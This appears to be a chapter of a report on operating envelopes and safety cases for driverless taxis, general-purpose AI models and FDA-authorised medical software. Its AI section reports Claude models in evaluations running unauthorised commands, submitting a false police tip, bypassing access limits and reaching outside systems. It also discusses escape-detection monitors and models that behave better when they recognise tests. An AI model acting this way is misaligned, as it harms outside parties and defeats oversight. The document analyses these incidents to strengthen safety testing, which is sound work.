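The reviewer also needs the raw logs. Lin and colleagues observe that the developer or operator usually has the fullest records and may have an interest in the outcome. With the logs, a reviewer can trace a random sample of drives from trip request to score and find missing drives that a summary would not show.

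The unsound envelope may be as safe as the sound one, since both cover the same nine conditions. The reviewer should therefore ask for new drives and exit trials rather than a different boundary.

### General-purpose models

Nobody can list everything that people might ask a general-purpose language model to do, the way engineers can list roads and types of weather. Lee and colleagues note that such a model's behaviour varies with the wording of a request and that its risks change when developers retrain it or connect it to new tools. A business that builds on another company's model may not control which version it runs, because the provider can update the model without notice. An envelope certified for one version could then end up covering an untested one.

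Limits on subject matter are particularly hard to check. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes openly harmful requests from harmless ones that could still lead to harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. "No dangerous medical advice" is a poor boundary because someone has to judge the answer to know whether the model stayed inside it. Limits on who may use the model, which tools it has and which systems it can reach are easier to verify before the model acts.

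Developers of general-purpose models can instead organise a safety argument around possible routes to harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) into eight claims. One is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which roughly means that Anthropic has considered the routes that matter. This claim partly serves the same purpose as a car's operating boundary, but it is much harder to test because an overlooked route will not be on anyone's test plan.

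The same report lists limitations that would make good defeaters. For example, models may have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise evaluations more often, than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a low failure rate in testing will not carry over to use.

### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, restricted its testing after a series of failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government sites. In one of the form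 submissions, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It had already cut internet access for some of its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations, and it then did the same for all internal evaluations. According to Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the suspension will last until Anthropic has confirmed that its security and monitoring can stop such behaviour.

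"Evaluations without live internet access" is therefore a post hoc envelope. Like California's freeway ban, it was a reasonable precaution with an identifiable cause. The UK AI Security Institute also changed its practice after it deliberately allowed Claude Mythos 5 online for a hacking exercise, and the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

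#### Checking that evaluations stay offline

Earlier failures show why a safety case needs separate evidence that the deployment will stay inside this envelope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

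Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, which dated from January and came to light only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found all four again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to measure the search's reliability well. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also happened in evaluations built by the same partner, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds.

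Engineers could test the suspension by recording every outgoing connection with a device outside the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs. They could also plant configuration errors that lead to a decoy server and count how many the monitors catch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human.

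Trials should score the detection, the block and the human response separately. A classifier could detect every attempt and still fail to protect anyone if the block came too late. For detection alone, 299 independent attempts without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the classifier catches at least 99% of attempts like those in the trial.

#### Testing before access returns

Restoring internet access would widen the envelope, and that requires different evidence. Replaying the October cases would help check the repairs, but those cases are selection data because they prompted the restriction and probably shaped the new monitors. For a fair test, Anthropic would have to freeze the monitors and set the pass mark first, then use new tasks from people who had not worked on the monitors.

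Many of those tasks should be ambiguous or impossible, since Anthropic found that such tasks led to many of the unintended actions. The monitors would also have to recognise misuse of permitted access. An alarm for unexpected connections might not go off if a model submits a false form on a site it is allowed to visit.

Testers could run the tasks on copies of real websites, so that a missed action would harm nobody. But a model might recognise the copies and behave better on them than on the real sites. If the model passed, Anthropic could restore access in stages, starting with a few sites whose owners had agreed and with people watching each run.

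The suspension also reduces the evaluations' coverage. Many customers let models browse the web, and evaluations without live access provide little direct evidence about that use.

### Safety-case templates and their critics

Researchers disagree about how closely safety cases for such models should follow those used in older industries. Lee and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, think that traditional cases fit AI badly because they rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Their reusable templates allow for frequent updates and for tasks without a known right answer. For those tasks, a developer can argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces.

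Such a comparison is often the only one available, but Lee and colleagues point out that nobody may ever have formally certified the old system. A new system can therefore be no worse than the old one and still be unsafe. The comparison also needs to cover the same conditions for both, because an AI system that handles only the easy cases will look better than staff who handle all of them.

Feakins and colleagues instead criticise earlier safety cases for frontier models, which tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests at deployment did not reveal dangerous behaviour. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". In established practice, the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired, and a hazard log tracks each danger and the action taken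 against it. Without that work, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used merely to approve what the developer has already decided.

This criticism applies strongly to post hoc envelopes. A developer who keeps the conditions with the best scores is arguing from the fact that the system did not crash in them. A technical reason for excluding fog is stronger, because it does not depend on the scores. Fog should also stay in the hazard log after it is excluded, because it can still arrive mid-trip.

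But the comparison with aircraft is limited, because engineers design an engine to a specification, whereas developers discover much of what a language model can do only after training it. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well on such models. They suggest measures earlier in development, such as changing the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, but someone still has to test whether those measures worked. Safety cases for general-purpose models will therefore have to rely more on tests than those in aviation do.

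Templates could help with this, but the second developer in the running example could fill in every box of a form that required only claims and supporting evidence. A template for a post hoc envelope should also require the failed versions and the data that each one used up.

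## Automated vehicles: operating domains narrowed and widened in service

Companies and regulators have changed the operating envelopes of driverless taxis while the taxis were in service, and the record of those changes is unusually public. In the year from November 2025, Waymo began offering its customers freeway rides, stopped, resumed and stopped again. Many of the reasons appear in federal recall reports, so we can ask what evidence supported each boundary.

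### How engineers write down a driving domain

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives engineers a common vocabulary for describing an operational design domain (ODD). It sorts conditions into scenery (the road and its surroundings, including temporary features such as roadworks), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the car's own speed). An engineer who works through these groups has to decide whether "freeways" includes freeways with closed lanes, in fog, or with a police car holding back traffic. The standard helps developers describe a boundary precisely, but they still have to decide where it should lie.

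UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases first published in 2020, sets no required mileage or pass mark. Developers have to argue that they have covered the conditions in the domain and that the car can cope with leaving it. They also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold that warns when a claim in the safety case may be false. For a freeway service, one indicator might be how many closed lanes cars enter per 1,000 closures they encounter. If that rate crosses the threshold, the developer has to re-examine the claim, even if nobody has been injured.

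### California's rules

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles in April 2026. The state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the industry has no single overarching safety standard, so manufacturers choose their own standards and methods and describe how their evidence supports the safety case. They do not have to submit all of the evidence, which the department expects to be technical and very long, but the department can ask for more information and consult outside experts. A description is no substitute for the raw logs, so how well the department can check a safety case depends heavily on what it asks for.

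The adopted text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, sets these minimum distances for testing on public roads:

| Vehicle | Before a first deployment permit | Before an amendment that widens the permit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light vehicles | 50,000 miles | 25,000 miles |
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Heavy commercial vehicles | 500,000 miles with a driver and 500,000 without | 250,000 miles |

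The manufacturer has to drive these miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", so it cannot drive them all on one easy road. But the rule does not set how many miles must be driven in each condition, or how many failures are allowed over the total distance. The manufacturer reports its collisions, hard-braking events and breakdowns from the previous year, and the department judges whether the risk is unreasonable.

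Makers of heavy vehicles can count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states for each of the two testing permits. Their summary of that testing must cover a domain that is the same as the intended one or comparable to it. Makers of light vehicles cannot count miles from other states. This caution seems justified, because judging whether two domains are comparable is subjective. For example, safe driving on dry, straight interstates in Texas is little evidence that a truck can handle a foggy mountain pass in California.

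The rules also list the changes for which a manufacturer with a permit needs an approved amendment:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in the maximum speed
- a new geographic area
- removal of a restricted condition, such as fog or construction zones
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

The 15-mile-per-hour limit in this list is measured from the speed on the approved permit, so a company could not keep raising its maximum speed by ten miles per hour every year without an amendment. However, the list omits software updates, which is a significant gap. A company can replace the software that drives the car and keep the same approved domain, even though its test results describe the old version.

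### What 50,000 miles can show

If a car completes its 50,000 miles without a crash, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that it crashes at most about once every 16,700 miles. For the 25,000 miles required for an amendment, also completed without a crash, the limit would be about one crash every 8,300 miles.

Human drivers do far better than that. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) compares test distances with American accident rates. The table uses its figures.

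| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to show a rate no higher | Multiple of 50,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 32 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 78 |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 5,500 |

An average human driver would have about a 91% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a reported crash. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 39% chance. A clean record over this distance can therefore rule out only cars that crash far more than ten times as often as the average human driver.

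The evidence is weaker when the company expands its domain. Suppose it wants to add freeways, which will make up a tenth of its driving, and divides the 25,000 miles in proportion. Only 2,500 of them will be on freeways. If there are no crashes in those miles, the company can conclude only that the freeway crash rate is at most one per 830 miles.

Short tests can be more useful if they measure events that happen more often than crashes. If a car brakes hard 100 times in 50,000 miles, the developer knows the rate of hard braking to within about 20%. But someone then has to show that cars that brake hard less often also crash less often. This may not be true, because a car that fails to notice a hazard may not brake at all.

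Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with a realistic allowance for some deaths, would take billions of miles. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale, and would need other kinds of evidence.

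That argument still holds for a new system, but fleets are now much larger than the ones it was based on. By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles on public roads. Its software and domain changed over the several years this took, so those miles do not test one version in one envelope. The 275-million-mile requirement also applies only if nobody dies. One death raises it to about 435 million miles.

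### Waymo's first year on freeways

Waymo opened freeways to paying customers in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. By then, it had been giving freeway rides to employees and their guests for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. This was a sensible way to widen the envelope, since the first passengers knew they were trying something new. The strength of the evidence from those rides depends on how many lane closures the cars encountered, and a year of ordinary freeway traffic could include few.

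*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, lists the first known incidents, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In each, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had better ways of learning about closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active freeway construction zones. The software had either failed to recognise the zones or prioritised avoiding another hazard. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* reported that the pause covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and that Waymo was also working on how its cars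 handle flooded roads.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed a car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and let remote staff help a car that had entered one.

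Customers had to wait longer, until late July, when freeway service began returning in Phoenix, with San Francisco and Los Angeles to follow within days (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes Waymo as saying it was resuming freeway service across its whole service area, "including areas with construction".

The May boundary rested on strong evidence, because seven cars had just failed in the same way. The public evidence for reopening was much weaker. The recall report describes the software changes in some detail, but it contains no test results, no count of closures the new version had handled, and no pass mark. Waymo may have had such results, but nobody outside the company could tell whether they came from new closures or mainly from replays of the ones that had prompted the repair.

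#### The second closure

The failures came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites a later set of recall papers that list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The Burlingame incident that led to California's freeway ban may be the same event as the three on 9 November, although Potter dates it to 5 November.

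The ban followed on 11 November and applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A department spokesperson told reporters that the new incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the events of 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The department was therefore responding to the failure of earlier corrective actions as well as to the new incidents.

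Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reported that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. California's order did not require this, but it made sense because the same software was driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and nothing about the failure was specific to California's roads.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not respond properly to police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished updating the cars to fix this on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no permanent remedy as of 30 November and was keeping the cars off freeways.

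#### Did the June update help?

There were 13 known entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts cannot show how much the update helped without the number of closures that cars met in each period. The fleet was larger in the autumn and was also driving on freeways in Austin, while in the spring Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the period. The update may have helped a good deal and still left a serious problem.

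The 13 spring entries may also represent as few as three independent failures, which makes any estimated rate very uncertain. Five happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area, and cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they reach the same cones.

Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. In December 2025, the company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that all affected cars had received software to stop them from moving off while a bus's red lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked. Most of the violations under investigation came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In both cases, the explanation of the fault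 was convincing and the repair was plausible, but neither was a good substitute for a test on new cases.

### What a return to freeways would have to show

In California, the manufacturer submits data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the department lifts the restriction once the department is satisfied. The rules do not set a mileage for lifting a restriction. The department has given no timetable, according to Potter.

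This flexibility is useful because miles would be a poor measure here. If a car meets a closed lane once every 5,000 freeway miles, a test of 25,000 miles, the distance for an ordinary amendment, would include about five closures. A car that wrongly entered one closure in ten would have a 59% chance of avoiding all five.

The test should count closures instead. To show with 95% confidence that cars enter at most 1% of the closures they meet, Waymo would need 299 independent closures without an entry. At one closure every 5,000 miles, that would take about 1.5 million miles. Seven cars passing the same set of cones on the same night would count as one closure, or only slightly more. The sample would have to include both closed ramps and closed lanes, in several cities, because the Phoenix and Bay Area failures differed.

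The incidents from spring and autumn are selection data, so they cannot count towards the 299. The 299 have to be new closures that the cars encounter after Waymo has frozen the software and registered the pass mark.

Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A specialist who sees the car heading for the cones will take over before it reaches them. This protects road workers, but it also means a dangerous car could pass with a perfect score if testers counted only entries into the closure. Testers could instead count every takeover near a closure as a failure, or engineers could simulate what the car would have done next, but they would have to choose the rule before seeing the results.

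Some situations are too rare to test by waiting for them to happen. Police traffic breaks, in which a patrol car weaves across the lanes to slow traffic, would probably have to be staged on a closed road. Staging can provide enough cases, but staged breaks may be more orderly than real ones, so Waymo would need at least a few real breaks to check that its cars behave the same way in both.

Waymo might be able to return to freeways sooner under a narrower boundary that excluded every stretch with a planned closure and sent cars another way. Highway agencies schedule many closures in advance, including those that the cars entered in Phoenix, so dispatchers could check the boundary before each trip without relying on the car to recognise cones. The cars would meet far fewer closures, but they would still need to pass a test on emergency closures and work that starts early, which the boundary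 would not cover.

Waymo had narrowed its domain this way in an earlier 2026 recall over flooded roads, for which NHTSA recorded tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy. Such limits can reduce exposure within days, while new software takes weeks. The limits still need checking, because the forecasts or closure schedules they rely on can be wrong.

The open recall is a further obstacle. California's rules let the department suspend a permit immediately if the driving system is under an open federal recall, so the department could have gone further than a freeway ban. Even strong test results might not satisfy the department while Waymo was still telling the federal regulator that it had no remedy.

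### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

In November 2026, Fortune reported an analysis by Waymo of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo's cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A difference this large over that distance is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its meaning depends on who the comparable drivers are.

Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published the company's method in a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles. They counted crashes from the reports that Waymo must send to the federal regulator, and compared the rate per mile with that of human drivers in the same areas, using police crash records and estimates of distance driven. They included every crash with a reported injury, regardless of fault, even if another driver had hit a Waymo car from behind at a red light.

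Police never hear about some injury crashes between human drivers, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own. Kusano and colleagues therefore raised the human figures, using a federal estimate that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. This adjustment accounts for only part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. For example, if the adjusted human rate were four injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate would be 82% lower, at 0.72. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.7, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower.

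The 2025 comparison covered only surface streets, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so adding only Waymo's freeway miles would make the cars look safer than they are. Including human freeway miles when the cars never use freeways would make them look less safe. The 82% figure provides little information about freeways, because the data ended in June 2026 and Waymo's customers had been able to use freeways for only about six months before the May pause.

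#### When the company chooses the roads

Waymo decides where its cars go, so the average human driver in a city may be a poor comparison. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in the city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is three. If a robotaxi fleet has a rate of 1.5, that looks like a 50% reduction.

| Share of the fleet's miles in the centre | Human rate on the same mix of roads | Fleet's rate | Reduction |
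|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, the same as human drivers | 3.0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 75% | 5.0 | 1.5 | 70% |
| 5% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 32% |

The company's figures could therefore improve if it avoided dangerous streets and worsen if it served them. To correct for this, Waymo's researchers divide each city into small areas, calculate a human crash rate for each, and weight those rates by how much the robotaxis drive there. Robotaxis tend to work in busy central districts, so this correction can raise the human benchmark as well as lower it.

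Matching by location does not correct for differences in time of day, weather or route. Two drivers on the same street may face different risks if one drives mostly at night. A fleet can pause in a storm while commuters drive home through it, and a car can plan a route that avoids a difficult left turn within the same small area. These choices may be good safety practice, but they mean that part of the measured benefit comes from choosing easier driving rather than from driving better.

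Researchers from Waymo, universities and insurance organisations addressed these problems in the RAVE checklist (2024), which covers retrospective comparisons of automated vehicles with human drivers. Its recommendations are to use the same definition of a crash for both, match driving conditions as closely as the data allow, and be open about the methods and the limits of the conclusions. These steps make comparisons easier to check, but they do not settle how a company should treat a domain that it has changed in response to failures.

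That question will arise if Waymo publishes its next comparison while its cars are still off the freeways. Removing human freeway miles from the benchmark would make the comparison fair for surface streets. But it would describe a smaller service than the one Waymo offered in October, and readers would need to know that the company and a regulator had removed freeways because the cars did badly on them. The simplest solution would be to report each type of road separately and keep publishing the freeway record.

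### A good average with a dangerous exception

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough to call a fleet safe. He says a developer must also avoid shifting risk onto particular groups, such as pedestrians, and fix dangerous patterns of behaviour when they appear. He has also long warned that early fleets had driven too little to support claims about deaths. Waymo's mileage has weakened that objection, but at the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's table, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths, which is too few for a precise comparison.

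His objection to averages is harder to answer with more miles. Suppose a fleet has 0.72 injury crashes per million miles, against four for human drivers. If one mile in 10,000 is inside a closed construction zone, and the fleet has an injury crash there every 2,000 miles, its rate in those zones is 125 times the average human rate. Yet these crashes raise the fleet's overall rate only from 0.72 to 0.77, still 81% below the human rate. A passenger might reasonably prefer the robotaxi to an ordinary taxi, but people working in those zones would be right to want it banned.

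Keeping a safer fleet off the freeway may put more people in human-driven cars, and human drivers also enter construction zones, sometimes drunk or at high speed. This is a serious objection, and a regulator should want to know how often human drivers make the same mistake. But it supports closing only the dangerous part of the domain, which is roughly what California did. Waymo's surface-street service continued, preserving most of whatever benefit the 82% represents.

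The real closures do not appear in Waymo's injury figures, because the company reports no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. Eleven entries without an injury are weak reassurance, since even if all 11 were independent, they would be compatible with an injury rate of nearly one in four.

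## Medical AI: intended-use claims and the studies behind them

The operating envelope of a medical device is usually a few sentences on its label that people have to apply, whereas software can keep a driverless car within a mapped area. The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence for many of its decisions, so outsiders can compare a company's claim with the study behind it.

### What an intended-use claim limits

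For software that marks possible disease on scans, the FDA suggests a fill-in sentence for the intended-use claim, with blanks for the users, the patients or data, the disease, and the type of imaging. Filling in "radiologists" excludes family doctors, and filling in "chest CT" excludes X-rays.

Claims for other devices have similar limits. Clairity's Allix5 estimates a patient's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a screening mammogram. The software consultancy Innolitics reproduces the FDA's decision summary in *Allix5*. The claim covers patients with no known breast cancer and images from two models of Hologic mammography machine. Under the claim, doctors should consider the score only after a radiologist has finished reading the mammogram.

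American doctors may generally use an authorised device on patients outside its indications, but the company selling it may not promote that use. Software can enforce some intended-use limits, for example by rejecting images from unsupported machines. A limit that depends on a patient's medical history works only if somebody knows the history and respects the limit.

A company can narrow its claim after its study and before authorisation. Suppose it applies to sell software for chest X-rays from any machine, but in its study the software misses twice as many tumours on images from portable machines as on images from other machines. The company could remove portable machines from the indications, keep them with a warning, or improve the software and test it again. If it removes them, the study's results for the other machines are part of the data used to choose the narrower claim.

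Such changes are hard for outsiders to see because decision summaries give the final wording and rarely the drafts. One check is to compare the indications with the study's entry criteria. For the three devices examined below, the indications are at least as broad as those criteria, so there is no sign that a patient group was excluded because of a bad result. The clearest public case of narrowed indications involves a drug, drotrecogin alfa.

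### What the FDA asks of claims about subsets

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) and its companion guidance cover detection software in radiology. They do not formally apply to the three devices below, but they set out what a company should do before it claims that a device works in a particular group.

A company does not have to prove performance separately in every group. It should include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases, to give an estimate and a confidence interval for each. The FDA asks for more when the company makes a specific claim about a group, such as "finds small nodules":

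- The company specifies the analysis before it collects the test data.
- The group contains enough cases to prove the claim with statistical significance.
- If there are several claims, the company adjusts for testing them all, using a method it chose in advance.
- Nobody picks test cases according to how the device performed on them.

Adjusting for multiple claims can require many more patients. Suppose a company must show that its software finds more than 80% of cancers, and the true figure is 90%. To have an 80% chance of showing this at a 5% error level, the company needs about 83 patients with cancer. If it makes the same claim for three separate groups and divides the error level equally among them, it needs about 122 patients with cancer in each group.

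The FDA also offers sample wording for a warning that a device "has been found to be ineffective" for patients with a certain condition and that doctors should not use it on them. A company can therefore exclude a group after seeing the results. Neither document calls for the company to retest the device on the remaining patients.

### Clairity: a group with too few cancers

Clairity tested Allix5 on 77,511 past mammography exams from 44,112 patients at five sites that had supplied no training data. Cancer was confirmed within five years of 1,723 of the exams. The main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that the software gives a higher score to a patient who develops cancer within five years than to one who does not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

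Clairity's goal, based on older risk calculators, was an AUC above 0.64, and the software reached 0.70 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.72). The software also had to be well calibrated, meaning that about 3% of patients given a 3% risk should develop cancer. It met this requirement in the study population as a whole, but not in every group.

| Group | Exams | Cancers | AUC (95% interval) | Acceptable calibration shown |
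|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 77,511 | 1,723 | 0.70 (0.69–0.72) | Yes |
| Breast implants | 1,738 | 21 | 0.73 (0.59–0.87) | No |
| Asian | 5,735 | 100 | 0.72 (0.67–0.77) | No |
| Under 50 | 20,156 | 249 | 0.68 (0.66–0.72) | No |
| 65 and over | 22,045 | 749 | 0.68 (0.66–0.70) | No |

Patients with implants had the highest AUC in this table, but with only 21 cancers in the group, the true AUC could have been well below 0.64. If the estimate had stayed at 0.73, the study would have needed about 50 cancers, or some 4,200 exams of patients with implants, for the lower limit to exceed the goal. If the true AUC were 0.70, it would have needed about 9,500 exams.

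The software's labelling and output carry a warning that nobody has demonstrated the software's effectiveness in patients with implants, but the indications do not exclude these patients or mention implants. FDA (2025) authorised the software on 30 May as a prescription device, so a doctor should see the warning before acting on the score.

The warning seems reasonable for implants, but lack of data is a poor explanation for the result in patients aged 65 and over. That group had 749 cancers, more than the 725 among those aged 50 to 64, for whom the software easily passed the calibration test. Yet the published list of limitations includes only implants, so a doctor who wants to know about older patients has to find the subgroup results in the user manual.

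#### Cancers that were already there

The AUC of 0.70 also includes some cancers that were already present. In 439 of the exams, the radiologist saw something suspicious and a biopsy confirmed cancer within 90 days. These made up about a quarter of all the cancers in the study. For a patient whose mammogram looks normal, the AUC without them, 0.66, is more relevant. Clairity had planned this analysis, and the result still met the goal.

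In eight of the 13 subgroups, however, the lower limit then fell below 0.64. Among Black patients, the estimate itself was 0.63, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.66. The FDA lists good performance in Black patients as a benefit of the device. The data support that in the whole study population, where the AUC for Black patients was 0.67, but give much weaker support for predicting cancers that nobody has yet found.

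Counting existing cancers also masked a calibration problem. In the highest-scoring tenth of exams, the software predicted an average risk of 9.05%, close to the observed 9.19%. With existing cancers excluded, it predicted 8.65%, but the observed risk was 5.73%. The label therefore carries a caution about any score above 5%, particularly above 10%.

The 5% boundary was set after the test results were known. It needs no further proof to serve as a warning about high scores, but Clairity would need new data to advertise that scores below 5% are accurate.

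### Apple: a missed goal and an authorisation

Apple's irregular rhythm feature uses the watch's pulse sensor to look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The watch records the gaps between heartbeats for a minute at a time while the wearer is still. It notifies the wearer if five of six successive recordings within 48 hours look irregular.

The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, describes a study of 226 people who had already received one notification. They wore the watch and a heart-monitoring patch together for about a week. The primary endpoint, the main result used to judge whether a study succeeds, was the share of irregular one-minute recordings in which the patch also showed atrial fibrillation. The result was 66.6%, with a lower confidence limit of 63.0%, which missed Apple's goal. The FDA blacked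 out the goal in the published documents, so outside readers can't tell how large the shortfall was.

The FDA authorised the feature in September 2018 anyway, citing the other results. During the study, 57 people received a further notification, and the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation in 45 of them (78.9%). In a post hoc analysis, 41.6% of all 226 people had atrial fibrillation at some point during the week. The condition can come and go, so a week without it does not prove that the earlier notification was wrong.

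There is a good argument for relying on the notifications. Wearers never see the result of a single recording, so the accuracy of notifications matters more to them, and Apple had listed it in advance as a secondary endpoint. But in the study report that FDA (2018) later released, Apple specified no hypothesis for that endpoint, so the result of 78.9%, with an interval of 66% to 89%, had no pass mark. Without one, we cannot calculate an error level for a decision based on that result.

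The decision was also controversial for its speed. The FDA granted the authorisation 33 days after receiving Apple's application on 9 August. According to Medtech Insight's *FDA Explains Why It Approved Apple Watch's De Novo*, this led people in the industry to ask whether Apple had received preferential treatment, which the FDA's then commissioner denied.

The claim was modest, and in one respect it fitted the study well. The study included only people whom the watch had already notified, so it could not show how many cases the watch misses. The indications accordingly state that the absence of a notification does not mean the absence of disease. They also exclude people under 22, because Apple had not tested the feature in them, and people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation.

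#### A later test with missed cases counted

For version 2 of the feature, Apple ran a study that could count missed cases, in people with and without a history of atrial fibrillation. The main analysis covered 432 of the 573 participants. According to Innolitics, the watch correctly identified 124 of 140 people with the condition (88.6%) and 290 of 292 without it (99.3%).

In that study, 124 of the 126 people the watch flagged (98%) had atrial fibrillation. But about a third of the people analysed had the condition, a far higher share than among ordinary wearers. If 2% of wearers have it, 10,000 wearers include 200 cases. At the study's rates, the watch would flag 177 of them and about 67 people without the condition, so about 73% of flagged wearers would have it. Because the study found only two false alarms, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.5%, in which case only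 about 42% of flagged wearers would have the condition.

### Software that gives no result

Cognoa's autism aid is for children aged 18 months to six years whose parents, carers or doctors are worried about their development. A parent answers questions and uploads videos, trained analysts review the videos, and a health professional fills in another questionnaire. A machine-learning program then returns "positive", "negative" or "no result".

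The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, compares the software with diagnoses by specialists who did not know its answers.

| Software's answer | Autistic children | Other children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 57 |
| No result | 58 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 303 | 425 |

The headline figures, a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 79%, would change if they included the 290 children (68% of the total) for whom the software gave no result.

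| Measure | Children who got an answer | All children |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children whom the software identified | 63 of 64 (98%) | 63 of 122 (52%) |
| Other children whom it cleared | 56 of 71 (79%) | 56 of 303 (18%) |
| Correct answers overall | 119 of 135 (88%) | 119 of 425 (28%) |

Giving no result is much better than giving a wrong diagnosis, and the software was wrong about only 16 of the 425 children. The first column is the right one if the aim is to avoid misleading doctors, but the second matters more if it is to spare families a long wait for a specialist. A clinic that referred every child with a positive answer or no result would still refer 368 of the 425, or 87%.

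Cognoa set goals in advance that more than 65% of positive results and more than 85% of negative results had to be correct, and it met both. It planned only to measure the share of children who got no result and set no limit on it, so software that gave results for far fewer children could have met the same goals. A better plan would also set a minimum share of children who must get a result.

The software also gave an answer more often for autistic children (52%) than for others (23%), which makes its results depend on the mix of children a clinic sees. In the study, 29% of the children were autistic. If only 10% of a clinic's children were autistic, and the software performed the same way within each group, the share of positive answers that were correct would fall from 81% to about 54%, well below Cognoa's goal.

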